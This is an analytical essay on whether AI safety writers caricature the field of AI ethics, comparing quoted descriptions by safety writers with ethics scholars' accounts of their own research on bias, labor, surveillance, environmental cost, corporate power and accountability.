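# Do AI safety writers caricature AI ethics?

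## The complaint and how it can be tested

AI ethics and AI safety are neighboring fields of research and advocacy about the harm AI can do. People in AI ethics study how AI systems, and the organizations behind them, treat people and society. For example, they study which applicants a bank's model turns down, whom the police arrest because of a faulty face match, and who labels the training data and for what pay. People in AI safety try to prevent serious accidents, misuse and loss of human control over AI systems, and many of them consider human extinction a possible outcome.

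Ethics scholars complain that safety writers reduce AI ethics to bias statistics and rude chatbots, and leave out most of the field's research.

### Where the two groups came from

Both fields took their present shape in the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of researchers from both. Ethics researchers drew on older traditions of studying technology and society, and their work gained momentum when systems already in use began doing visible damage. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) names some of the landmark studies, including ones on face-analysis programs with unequal error rates and on a health-care algorithm that under-referred Black patients. Bias has therefore been a concern of AI ethics from the start, and the dispute is over whether it is the field's only concern.

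The two main AI ethics venues, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both date from 2018.

Safety researchers began with the problem of getting an AI system to act as people intend, which they call alignment. Bo and colleagues trace the idea to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about artificial general intelligence as a threat to human existence. The safety community grew up largely outside universities. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that it has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. Its members publish at general machine-learning conferences, as preprints and on blogs, and they argue on LessWrong and the EA Forum, discussion sites that serve the rationalist and effective altruist movements. According to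 a newspaper guide from April 2023, reprinted as ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, "AI safety" once meant practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

The groups overlap more than people tend to think. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found researchers on both sides working on the same problems: explaining a model's behavior, benchmarks that fail to measure what they should, weak regulation, and building human values into a system. A newer body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, holds an annual conference for both.

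### The pause letter

The tension was already some years old when it became front-page news in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and the signatories asked all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The first work cited in its first footnote was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper about the risks of large language models.

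Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, all criticized the letter, as did Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose work was cited in the same footnote, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. They objected that the signatories had put speculative dangers ahead of harm already under way. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing someone implied only that the person endorsed the sentence in question. Reporters soon began publishing guides to the camps, such as Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023). McQue published another for NPR in September 2026, *The AI safety debate is confusing*, but it describes many competing voices and rejects the picture of two sides.

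The letter is weaker evidence for the ethics scholars' complaint than its fame suggests. Its signatories did not describe AI ethics, so they can be accused of neglecting it but not of caricaturing it. They also addressed part of the ethics agenda, accountability, by asking for independent audits, new regulators and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

The clearest case in the episode of AI ethics being described too narrowly came from a journalist. Reuters summed up the critics' "more immediate concerns" with the example of racist or sexist biases. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, had asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. So a narrow picture of AI ethics can circulate widely without safety writers having created it.

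### Three claims in one complaint

The complaint is that AI safety writers reduce AI ethics to bias metrics and offensive outputs, and ignore its work on labor, surveillance, environmental impact, corporate power and accountability. This combines three claims, any one of which could be true even if the other two are false.

**The reduction claim** is that safety writers say AI ethics is only about bias. A bias metric measures how differently a system treats groups of people, such as the gap in error rates between women and men. Nobody disputes that ethics researchers measure bias, so the claim depends on whether safety writers say the field covers nothing else.

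**The confusion claim** is that safety writers mix up unfair decisions with offensive outputs. A bank's model makes an unfair decision if it rejects more women than equally creditworthy men, and the women may never learn of it. A chatbot produces an offensive output if it prints a slur, which everyone in the conversation sees. Some cases sit between the two, such as politely worded text that always makes the nurse a woman. The difference matters in practice because a remedy for one problem can cause the other, and a writer who calls both problems "bias" cannot express that. Silva cites several papers that found that toxicity filters and similar interventions harm minority users, especially speakers of African American English.

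**The omission claim** is that safety writers leave out five subjects:

- labor, which includes the people who label and filter training data and the workers whom software manages;
- surveillance, such as face recognition by the police;
- environmental cost, above all the energy that large models use;
- corporate power, including the influence of companies over research about them;
- accountability, meaning who answers for a system's harm and how an injured person can seek redress.

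*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the popular stereotypes of AI ethics and AI safety in order to rebut them. Its stereotypical ethicist worries about bias and fairness, but also about power imbalances, the mistreatment of workers and environmental sustainability, and wants developers held accountable. Of the five supposedly missing subjects, only surveillance is absent. If this is the stereotype people hold, the omission claim is less plausible.

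It is hard to know how much weight to give this. Bristow and colleagues say in *Views on AI Aren’t Binary — They’re Plural (Extended Abstract)* that they relied heavily on press articles, personal blogs and social media posts, and that they withheld some references to protect individuals, so a reader can't work out how much of the stereotype came from safety writers. They also remark that people often understand the word "ethics" shallowly, as a list of faults in models such as bias and unfairness, which is close to the reduction claim. But they think this loses the breadth of moral philosophy and its applications to technology, which is a somewhat different loss from the one in the complaint.

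### When a portrayal is a caricature

Every short description of a field leaves things out, so omission alone doesn't make a portrayal a caricature. One workable test is to classify each portrayal by what, if anything, is wrong with it. A portrayal is *false* if the field's output contradicts it, *exaggerated* if it overstates a real feature of the field, and a *harmless simplification* if what it omits doesn't change any argument the writer builds on it.

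Suppose AI ethics consisted of 100 papers, of which 45 measure bias, 10 concern holding companies to account, and 45 are about other things. A safety writer then writes in an essay, "AI ethicists measure bias." As a description of the field, this exaggerates something real, because only 45 of the 100 papers measure bias. Whether the exaggeration matters depends on what comes next in the essay.

Suppose the writer concludes that a good score on a bias test doesn't show that a model will refuse to help build a weapon. Including the other 55 papers doesn't change that conclusion, so the simplification was harmless. Suppose instead the writer concludes that ethicists have nothing to offer a legislator drafting a liability law. The 10 accountability papers count against that conclusion, and the exaggeration is damaging because the argument worked only by leaving them out. If the writer had stated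 that "no ethicist studies corporate accountability", the same 10 papers would make that statement false, whatever conclusion the writer drew from it.

A single paper can refute a claim that uses "none" or "only", but refuting "mostly" requires counting papers. A description written in 2018 should be judged against the field as it was in 2018. The test does not establish a writer's motive, and exaggerating out of ignorance misleads readers as much as doing so deliberately.

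### Whose ethics, and whose safety

The test compares a portrayal with "the field's output", which is hard to define because people use "AI ethics" for at least four different bodies of work.

Conference papers are the easiest to collect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES, a boundary that anyone can check but that leaves out a great deal. Silva instead used a language model to sort papers from ten conferences by content, and about two thirds of the papers classified as ethics had appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Silva acknowledges a weakness in this approach: the model applies definitions that the researchers wrote, and those definitions are the main design decision. Under one of the rules, a paper on social bias in language models counts as ethics unless it treats the bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced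 systems. Such a boundary includes technical fairness work by engineers who may never have called themselves ethicists, which probably makes the field look more occupied with bias than the proceedings of FAccT and AIES alone would.

There is also a wider scholarly and activist literature of books, essays, reports and campaigns. In Scientific American, Bender and Alex Hanna named a spreading surveillance dragnet and wage theft by management software among the present dangers of AI. *AI Harms Are Already Here*, from the research institute Data & Society, called for regulation centered on accountability. Someone who equates AI ethics with this literature will find it absurd to say that the field is only about bias. But the literature has no proceedings and no clear boundaries, so nobody can say what share of it concerns any given subject.

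For many people in the technology industry, "AI ethics" has meant a team at their own company. Those teams were shrinking when the quarrel broke out. On 29 March 2023, Fortune (2023) relayed a report that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all cut their responsible-AI staff in recent months. Companies, governments and campaign groups also publish statements of principle, which differ by author. A comparison in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) found that private-sector documents covered the narrowest range of topics and concentrated on problems that seem to have a technical fix, such as privacy and explainability. Documents from nongovernmental organizations covered the broadest range and put more stress on accountability. A safety researcher at an AI company who knows ethics from the employer's own principles may therefore give a description that is accurate about everything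 he or she has seen but too narrow to describe the scholarship well.

The boundary can also help safety writers. In *Ideal theory in AI ethics* (2020), a critic within the field complained that tech workers' organizing and the labor conditions behind the industry's profits are "rarely taken up by AI ethics scholars". If that was true of the academic literature in 2020, a safety writer who said the same that year was repeating an ethicist's criticism.

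Safety writers are no easier to define. For the purpose of the complaint, they are people who publish as part of the AI safety community, whether in papers, books, journalism or forum posts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built their safety collection from an existing set of peer-reviewed papers plus the output of 35 labs and individual researchers. They acknowledge that it may miss discussions on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (a related site for technical work), where unguarded remarks about ethicists would probably appear. Bo and colleagues avoided having to define the groups by letting people identify themselves as working on safety or ethics, and then grouped them by type of research rather than by camp.

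Silva found that the new labels closely matched those in an earlier classification, *Mind the Gap!* by Roytburg and Miller, on which papers were ethics. The labels differed more on safety, because Roytburg and Miller had counted research on robustness and explainability as safety.

Some people who sneer at AI ethics belong to neither group. Bristow and colleagues list several other factions, including the "effective accelerationists", who want AI development to go faster and have little patience with safety researchers either. Their jibes shouldn't count against safety writers. Within the safety community, a pseudonymous comment and a book by the head of a research organization both count as safety writing, but the book is much better evidence of what the community accepts.

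### What each kind of evidence can settle

Quotations are the only direct evidence of what safety writers say. With enough of the surrounding text, they also show which argument a portrayal supported, which is necessary for the test. But they are poor evidence of what is typical, because anyone who looks for a dismissive remark in a large online community will find one.

Ethics scholars' accounts of their own field can show what they consider central and where they disagree. But a scholar responding to a slight has some reason to stress the field's breadth, and a list of concerns doesn't show how many people work on each.

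That calls for content analysis, which means labeling each text in a set from a fixed list so that topics can be counted. This method is well suited to testing claims that use words like "only" and "mostly". Its results depend on which texts the researchers chose to include, and they don't measure importance, since a landmark investigation of data workers and a minor adjustment to a fairness formula each count as one paper. Silva's figures are also based on titles and abstracts, with one primary topic per paper, so a study of hiring software that spends a chapter on labor conditions may well be counted only under fairness.

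Judging whether an omission is harmless requires reading the omitted research. Leaving out studies of surveillance or corporate power matters little unless their findings bear on the safety writer's argument. Finally, citations, joint authorship and surveys can show whether safety researchers encounter this work at all. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that most papers in either field do not engage with the other. This lack of contact might explain why a safety researcher misrepresents AI ethics, but it can't establish that any have, because a researcher who never mentions AI ethics hasn't portrayed it.

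## What safety writers say AI ethics is about

Most safety writers who describe AI ethics mention bias. Some mention nothing else, and others add one or two of the five disputed subjects. The fullest definition, on a reference site that safety advocates run for newcomers, covers three of the five. The rudest writers tend to give the least detail about what ethicists study.

### Jokes and dismissals

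The harshest remarks are on the community's discussion forums. One poster likened AI safety to the FBI, which must prepare for serious and often hypothetical threats, and AI ethics to a mall cop, who needs to be visible and help shoppers feel good. The poster complained that the tech industry was giving the FBI's budget to the mall cop. Under another post, a commenter defined AI ethics as building an AI that won't embarrass itself at a San Francisco dinner party.

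The mall-cop post doesn't list any subjects, so it doesn't reduce AI ethics to bias or leave out labor in particular. Its writer was tired of hearing about "AI ethics" from people and companies in the tech industry, and so may have been targeting corporate programs more than scholarship. The dinner-party joke does reduce the field to offensive outputs. But in the next line the same commenter mocked alignment as advancing AI capabilities while feeling vaguely guilty about it, and I doubt any reader took either line as a definition.

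A third forum post is more serious and therefore more damaging. Its writer argued that AI ethics and alignment have little in common, because ethics deals with the bounded problem of biased models that treat groups unfairly, while a misaligned AI could do almost anything. This argument depends on defining AI ethics narrowly. If ethicists also study who controls AI companies and who is accountable for the harm those companies do, the two fields have a good deal in common, since safety advocates want to constrain the same companies.

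Eliezer Yudkowsky shows a different kind of contempt. In an undated exchange reproduced in *Yudkowsky on AGI ethics*, he predicted that "ethical" discussion would be a "cheap, easy, attention-grabbing distraction" from the technical work that decides whether things turn out well. He was replying to someone who had mentioned a Cornell course on the societal and ethical challenges of AI and a labor economist's talk about policy, so he was dismissing a fairly broad range of discussion.

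### Bias as the main example

Kelsey Piper tried to explain the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics to Vox readers in August 2022. In *AI poses present risks and future ones*, Piper (2022) wrote that AI ethics teams focus especially on data privacy and bias. Her example of bias was a woman who gets a lower credit card limit than a man with identical qualifications. This is an unfair decision, so she didn't confuse unfair decisions with offensive outputs.

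Piper named none of the five disputed subjects, although privacy is close to surveillance. One of her reasons for wanting the camps to get along was that alignment is the problem of bias on a far larger scale, since in both cases people hand decisions to systems they don't understand. That argument works for bias but not for badly paid data workers or the electricity a model uses, which would remain problems even if everyone understood the model perfectly. So the article exaggerates a real feature of the field, and this argument depends on the exaggeration, though her appeal for better relations doesn't.

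The article mentions corporate power, but as an obstacle to ethicists rather than a subject they study. Piper wrote that many of them would like to do more but face corporate cultures that don't take them seriously. She also reported that many alignment people see much of the ethics work at top AI labs as glorified public relations. Some ethicists would agree. Piper quoted Meredith Whittaker, a former AI ethics researcher at Google, who tweeted that she had an AI ethics joke but needed approval from PR, legal and the Department of Defense before she could tell it.

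Piper also wrote that the alignment camp often doesn't know what problems the ethics people are working on, which supports a milder version of the ethics scholars' complaint. The sentence appears in a paragraph about how ethicists see the dispute, so it is unclear whether she was speaking for herself or for them. But she backed it up with a remark by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had written that some people in long-term AI policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the immediate harms of AI. That is a significant admission from someone at a company that safety researchers founded, but it is about neglecting the field's concerns, not misdescribing them.

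Piper's description became narrower as other people passed it on. The Genetic Literacy Project (2022) published an excerpt in which an ellipsis replaced the sentence about privacy and bias. A digest by the Royal Australian Air Force named two branches of "AI ethical research", bias and alignment, and left privacy out. The digest comes close to the caricature that ethics scholars object to. Neither organization belongs to the safety community, and both narrowed the description just by shortening an article that was already somewhat narrow.

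Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, described AI ethics in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022, a few months into a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI. After warning that he was going to "oversimplify radically", he said that AI ethics means mainly worrying about current AIs "being racist or things like that". He discussed racist text that GPT might repeat from the internet, then OpenAI's filters against hate speech, bad medical advice and advocacy of violence. He added that ethics people also worry about greedy companies using machine learning to become "even more obscenely rich".

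Of the named writers, Aaronson comes closest to caricaturing AI ethics. He described the field in terms of offensive outputs and treated a company's content filters as part of the same topic. He did mention corporate power, but only mockingly. His conclusion was still generous. He wanted a single scientific field to cover every worry about AI, from the most immediate to the most speculative, and the research he left out strengthens the case for one.

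*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) includes a much-quoted 2023 comparison by Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer. Hinton said he considered the possibility that digital intelligence will replace humans as the "apex intelligence" a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, although these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He was ranking dangers, not describing the field of AI ethics. Naming only bias and discrimination probably didn't distort the ranking, because he was weighing present harm against the loss of human control over the world, and a longer list of present harms is unlikely to have changed his order. Innovation Leader also reported a discussion in which he outlined six concerns about AI, with bias and discrimination first.

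Yudkowsky returned to the subject in March 2024, when a reporter asked him about the widening use of the word "safety". According to Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, he wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making sure that banks' AIs make fair loans. Like Piper, he chose an unfair decision as his example. This simplification is harmless, because his point that different risks need different names would be just as good if he had listed ten subjects.

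He added that most people in "the field of AI bias" had been scornful of extinction risk, and guessed that they were trying to broaden every term for anti-extinction work to kill that work. It is unclear from the quotation whether "the field of AI bias" was his name for AI ethics as a whole or only for the researchers who study bias. The name would be extremely reductive in the first case, but there would be nothing wrong with it in the second.

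### Broader descriptions

In May 2023 more than 100 AI professors signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics replied that it distracted from present harm. Brauner and Chan (2023), volunteers who had helped to write the statement and collect signatures, responded that August in TIME with *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. They named human rights abuses, systemic discrimination and entrenched power imbalances among the ongoing problems. They described how the Dutch tax authority, using risk profiles created with AI, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. They partly blamed limited accountability, and they proposed independent audits, democratic oversight of computing power and data, and more public money for research outside industry.

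Brauner and Chan described present harm, not AI ethics by name, and they didn't mention data workers, surveillance or environmental damage. But they had reason to be broad, because they argued that present and future harms have the same root causes, such as competitive pressure and weak accountability. They could hardly have made that argument about bias statistics alone.

Häggström's essay is the most careful comparison by a single safety writer. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, says that his work in AI ethics had mostly been teaching and committee service, and that his heart was on the safety side. He listed, as examples of AI ethics issues, bias and its effect on social justice, misinformation and threats to democracy, intellectual property, privacy, and the energy use and carbon footprint of AI systems. Environmental impact is the only disputed subject on his list.

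Häggström's list is fair, but one of the subjects it omits, corporate power, affects his argument. He observed that ethicists who reject extinction risk rarely explain why, and he concluded that there is reason to look for psychological explanations. Someone who studies corporate power might object for a different reason, which is that talk of all-powerful AI can help the companies that sell it. Häggström mentioned the suspicion that people raise safety concerns deliberately to distract from real issues, but he called it a conspiracy theory. Bristow and colleagues treat the commercial value of the extinction story as a real complication and count it among the questions on which people disagree. A risk can be both profitable to talk about and real, so this doesn't answer Häggström's main question, but it does offer a non-psychological explanation for the ethicists' attitude.

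Reference pages for newcomers are useful evidence because their writers aren't arguing against an opponent. AISafety.info is written by a team of specialists and volunteers, most concerned with existential risk. Its page *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* associates AI ethics with bias against marginalized groups, poor treatment of the crowd workers who help train AI, environmental impacts, and artists losing their livelihoods, and lists the field's principles as fairness, accountability and transparency. The page has no date, but a footnote quotes a Senate hearing held in May 2023, and the definition was still online in February 2026. The definition omits surveillance and corporate power, but I wouldn't call it a caricature.

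The same page explains "notkilleveryoneism", a facetious word that Yudkowsky and others use for preventing AI from exterminating humanity. They use it because they felt that terms such as "AI alignment" kept coming to refer to smaller risks. The word may well sound belittling to someone who works on those smaller risks, but it doesn't describe what ethicists study.

Two texts from 2026 show that safety writers can treat AI ethics very differently. David Krueger, a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, gave it half a sentence in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, where he described it as covering "things like Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency". He may have included accountability only because it is in the name of the FAccT conference.

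Transformer's article from that spring, *The AI safety movement needs normies*, urged safety advocates to take up job loss, surveillance and data centers. It mentioned content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour, and it quoted a campaigner on the unaccountable power of billionaire investors and executives. It covers more of the disputed subjects than any other safety text in this selection. But it treats them mainly as worries of voters and the people affected, not as subjects that an existing research field has studied for years, and an ethics scholar might reasonably find that more annoying than a joke about the field.

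In the spring of 2026, LessWrong's topic page *AI Ethics* did not define the field. It had only a notice that the page was a stub and a list of tagged posts. The posts ranked most relevant were about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the safeguards on Anthropic's models.

Safety writers' priorities show which risks they consider urgent, but not what they think AI ethicists do. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization from the effective altruist movement, estimates in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI, by which it means risks such as losing control of AI or a small group using it to seize power. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, opens his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* with catastrophic risks, which he divides into malicious use, an AI race,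 organizational risks and rogue AIs.

### Which of the five subjects appear

The table lists the descriptions by named people and organizations, ordered by date. The last column shows which of the five disputed subjects (labor, surveillance, environmental cost, corporate power and accountability) appear in each one. Privacy doesn't count as surveillance, and data centers count as environmental cost only if the writer mentions their energy use or pollution.

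| Who and when | Subjects mentioned | Disputed subjects named |
|---|---|---|
| Piper, August 2022 | Data privacy, racist or sexist results | None |
| Clark, August 2022, quoted by Piper | "Immediate problems" of AI in use | None |
| Aaronson, November 2022 | Racist AIs, biased training data, greedy companies | Corporate power |
| Hinton, 2023, quoted by Häggström | Bias and discrimination | None |
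| Brauner and Chan, August 2023 | Rights abuses, discrimination, power imbalances, weak accountability | Corporate power, accountability |
| Yudkowsky, March 2024, quoted by Albergotti | Unfair loans, bias | None |
| Häggström, June 2024 | Bias, misinformation, intellectual property, privacy, energy and carbon | Environmental cost |
| AISafety.info, online in February 2026 | Bias, crowd workers, environment, artists' livelihoods, accountability | Labor, environmental cost, accountability |
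| Krueger, about 2026 | Fairness, accountability, transparency | Accountability |
| Transformer, spring 2026 (present harms, not AI ethics by name) | Jobs, content moderators, surveillance, data centers, billionaires' power | Labor, surveillance, corporate power, accountability |
| LessWrong topic page, spring 2026 | No description | None |

Eight of the eleven descriptions mention bias, discrimination or fairness. Six name at least one of the five disputed subjects, but none names all five. Surveillance is mentioned least often, appearing only in the Transformer article, which isn't about AI ethics as a field. Labor appears in that article and one other description.

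None of the eleven writers says that AI ethics is *only* about bias, so their writing doesn't support the strict version of the reduction claim. The serious forum post on bounded problems comes close, but Piper wrote "especially focused", Aaronson wrote "mainly worried", and Häggström presents his list as incomplete.

The later descriptions in the table name more of the disputed subjects than the earlier ones. I wouldn't conclude from so few cases that safety writers have learned something since 2022, though they may have. People who set out to define a field will naturally list more of its subjects than people who mention it in passing. Aaronson was speaking to a student club, and Yudkowsky was giving a reporter a quotable line, whereas AISafety.info's volunteers had time to write and revise a definition.

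### What the two sides hold against each other

If safety writers thought AI ethics was narrow and trivial, their complaints about it should show that. Bristow and colleagues listed grievances for each side, as well as stereotypes. The stereotypes of ethicists already include caring about workers, power and the environment.

According to their list, safety people complain that ethicists dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without sound arguments. They say ethicists use words such as "fearmongering" instead of giving reasons, dismiss large language models as "spicy autocorrect", and punish people socially and professionally for raising concerns in good faith. Safety people also resent the accusation that a corrupt ideology inspires their work. None of these complaints is that ethics research is too narrow. The closest is a worry that working only on the harms ethicists care about might be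 like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic, which is a judgment about importance.

More surprisingly, the ethicists' own grievances don't include being reduced to bias metrics. They accuse safety people of hype, elitism, conflicts of interest and taking more than their share of money and attention. They also complain that safety people play down the harms, disregard ethicists' expertise, and dismiss their concerns as squabbles over status or as "pet issues". The complaint about bias metrics may be part of the one about disregarded expertise, or it may have become prominent only later. In a separate passage on terminology, Bristow and colleagues remark that people often read "ethics" as a mere list of model faults, but they don't blame safety writers or anyone else for this.

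Other accounts of the dispute give a similar impression. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) identify two main tensions. One is the argument that safety work distracts from present injustice, and the other is doubt about whether the ethicists' recommendations are tractable. That doubt seems to fit a field with sweeping social aims better than one that only calculates error rates.

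Häggström looked more closely at the literature and found that demands for the other side to stop talking came overwhelmingly from ethicists, apart from the occasional snide remark by Yudkowsky and comparisons like Hinton's. He had expected such demands from both sides. He added that the safety people he talks to are annoyed by ethicists' insistence that talk of extinction is harmful, but almost never by their actual work. This claim rests on private conversations with his own allies, so it is weaker evidence than his reading of the literature.

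The argument about distraction has at least been tested a little. Häggström cites an analysis by Grunewald, who found that various indicators of attention and funding for AI ethics clearly rose after the open letters of spring 2023. He also cites an experiment by Friedrich, in which people became more supportive of tackling ethics problems after reading about AI safety concerns. Neither study is conclusive. Grunewald couldn't separate the effect of the letters from everything else that happened that year, including the public's sudden interest in chatbots.

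### Offensive outputs and company filters

The second half of the complaint is that safety writers think ethicists spend their time on rude chatbots. Of the safety writers above, only Aaronson and the anonymous joker portray the field that way. The idea is common elsewhere, and it seems to come more from the products AI companies sell than from anything safety writers published.

Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, from June 2024, gives a chronology. Ethics specialists first warned about bias in software for policing, lending and hiring, where a faulty program could deprive someone of a loan, a job or their freedom. ChatGPT followed in 2022, trained on essentially the whole internet, including lies and hate speech. Retraining such models to be factual would have taken many months and a great deal of money, so companies added guardrails, which Axios calls "patchy fixes", to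 reduce bias, falsehood and hate in their products' output. When the guardrails were too strong, an image generator could produce an all-Black group of American founding fathers. Critics on the political right took this as proof that the companies' AI was "woke".

A guardrail of this kind is a product feature that keeps a chatbot from producing text that would embarrass its owner. It doesn't help someone whom a bank has turned down because of a model. But companies sold such filters as safety, and they also reorganized staff in ways that blurred the difference. For example, Google moved 90 percent of one of its AI ethics groups into its Trust and Safety team, as Albergotti reported.

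Some safety advocates objected to the blurring. Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti that people should name their specific concern, such as deepfakes, and not call everything safety. Yudkowsky's remark about fair loans was part of the same discussion. The article's loudest complaint about diversity in generated images came from Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who was attacking content moderation and wasn't speaking for the safety community.

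Krueger notes that racial and gender bias were major targets of the first alignment and safety efforts on large language models. He thinks this made it easier for the Trump administration and tech interests to conflate AI safety with "wokeness" and so to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Safety researchers have thus faced much the same caricature that ethics scholars complain of.

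AI ethicists certainly care about "offensive outputs", so a safety writer who mentions toxic text when describing the academic field isn't inventing a concern. In May, Fortune (2023) quoted Margaret Mitchell, who used to lead Google's AI ethics team, on what was actively harming marginalized people in tech. She listed hate language, toxicity and nonconsensual pornography alongside discrimination.

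A chatbot's refusals give the wrong idea of AI ethics, because offensive outputs are only a modest part of the research. Silva counted 690 papers on representational harms and social bias, about 16 percent of the ethics papers in the sample. Only some of these can be about offensive outputs, because representational harm also includes politely worded stereotypes. Another 883 papers were about allocative fairness, which concerns who gets loans, jobs, medical care and other goods. Some of the research on toxic text criticizes the filters that companies use to remove it, because they harm minority users.

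### How common the narrow picture is

These quotations are hand-picked, so they show that the portrayals exist but not how common they are. The selection is also biased, because Piper, Häggström, and Brauner and Chan all wrote to calm the quarrel and so were probably more considerate than the average safety writer.

Only a systematic count would settle the matter, and nobody seems to have published one for LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum. It wouldn't be especially hard, because the posts are public and dated. A researcher could draw a random sample of posts that mention AI ethics and record which subjects each one assigns to the field. The researcher would also need to note whether the writer means academic research, a company's ethics team or a chatbot's filters, because the most contemptuous remarks often seem to be about companies.

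## What ethics scholars say about their own field

Ethics scholars describe their field differently depending on their audience. When they answer people who warn of runaway AI, they say they work on exploited labor, surveillance and concentrated power. Among themselves, many complain that the field focuses too much on mathematical definitions of fairness and too little on power.

### The reply to outsiders

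The best-known reply was to the pause letter of March 2023. Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who are credited with "Stochastic Parrots", published a statement in response on 31 March. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quoted the three dangers they considered most pressing: companies exploit workers and commit "massive data theft" to make products that profit a few; the spread of synthetic media reproduces oppression and endangers the information people depend on; and the concentration of power in a few hands makes society more unequal. Labor and corporate power are central to this list, while bias is at most implied in the remark about oppression.

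The four quoted the letter's phrases about "powerful digital minds" and "human-competitive intelligence", and they rejected its premise that society must adapt to whatever disruption AI brings. In their view, people are racing to build larger systems for profit and could choose not to. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. One was watermarking, which helps people tell real media from synthetic, and which they had themselves proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the good parts.

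On Twitter, Bender summed up her concerns about language models as concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to both the information ecosystem and the natural one. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, which quoted her, noted that none of the concerns in "Stochastic Parrots" centered on AI being too powerful. The letter's signatories came closest to misrepresenting ethics research with this paper, but they did so by making it look more like safety research than it was, not by reducing it to bias metrics.

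Mitchell accused the signatories of neglect. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she told Reuters. Two computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, were milder in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with the signatories that misinformation, safety and the effect on jobs are all risks, but thought the letter mischaracterized each one. Data & Society endorsed the "Stochastic Parrots" authors' list of harms and criticized only the industry, which it didn't want setting the values for future systems. It recommended the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five principles that the White House had published in October 2022, as a starting point for regulation.

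Gebru had already criticized safety advocates by name. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of AI Safety*, written during the scandal over the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, she accused the effective altruist movement of driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems. As evidence of the movement's priorities, she cited 80,000 Hours' careers advice, which listed technical safety research.

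Bender's July 2023 essay comes closest to the complaint that people overlook ethics research. Two journalists had asked her about an apparent "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. In the essay's opening, which OODA Loop reproduced, she called the word ahistorical because the two groups were never one. OODA Loop adds in its summary that the framing "obscures important research". Bender was criticizing commentators who frame the matter this way, and she didn't accuse safety writers of misdescribing her field. She also described safety writers ungenerously, as people "making a lot of noise" about fears inspired by fantasies.

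Hanna and Bender gave the fullest list of subjects in February 2024, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Besides surveillance and wage theft, they named wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and hate speech in languages other than English. They wrote the most about labor, describing contractors who label disturbing material for low pay, artists whose work companies take without paying, and employers who lay people off and then rehire them for less to correct a machine's output.

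They also cited a safety text, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 extinction statement. They described its signatories as "hundreds of industry leaders" and left out the AI professors. They were arguing that talk of extinction is a corporate maneuver to distract regulators, and the professors' signatures are evidence against that. By the test for caricature, these ethics scholars made a damaging exaggeration.

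Later texts have less to do with safety writers. The AI Now Institute, which Meredith Whittaker co-founded, lists its aims in *A Roadmap for Action*: exposing how the AI industry works against ordinary people's interests, organizing workers, and reining in unaccountable power. Bender (2026), in a February lecture titled *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, urged humanities scholars to speak up about data theft, exploited labor, privacy, and the environmental damage from data centers. She suggested asking how the maker of any AI product treated the data workers and whether anyone could use the product for surveillance. She mostly criticized people who sell AI and researchers who liken language models to human beings.

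These replies cover all five disputed subjects, including surveillance, which safety writers rarely mention. But they come from a small circle. Bender wrote or co-wrote four of them, and Hanna is director of research at Gebru's institute, DAIR. Bo and colleagues describe the field more narrowly, though still sympathetically. They say AI ethics formed around fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability, with a distinctive concern for the communities that AI affects. Their description includes environmental harm and accountability, but not labor or corporate power.

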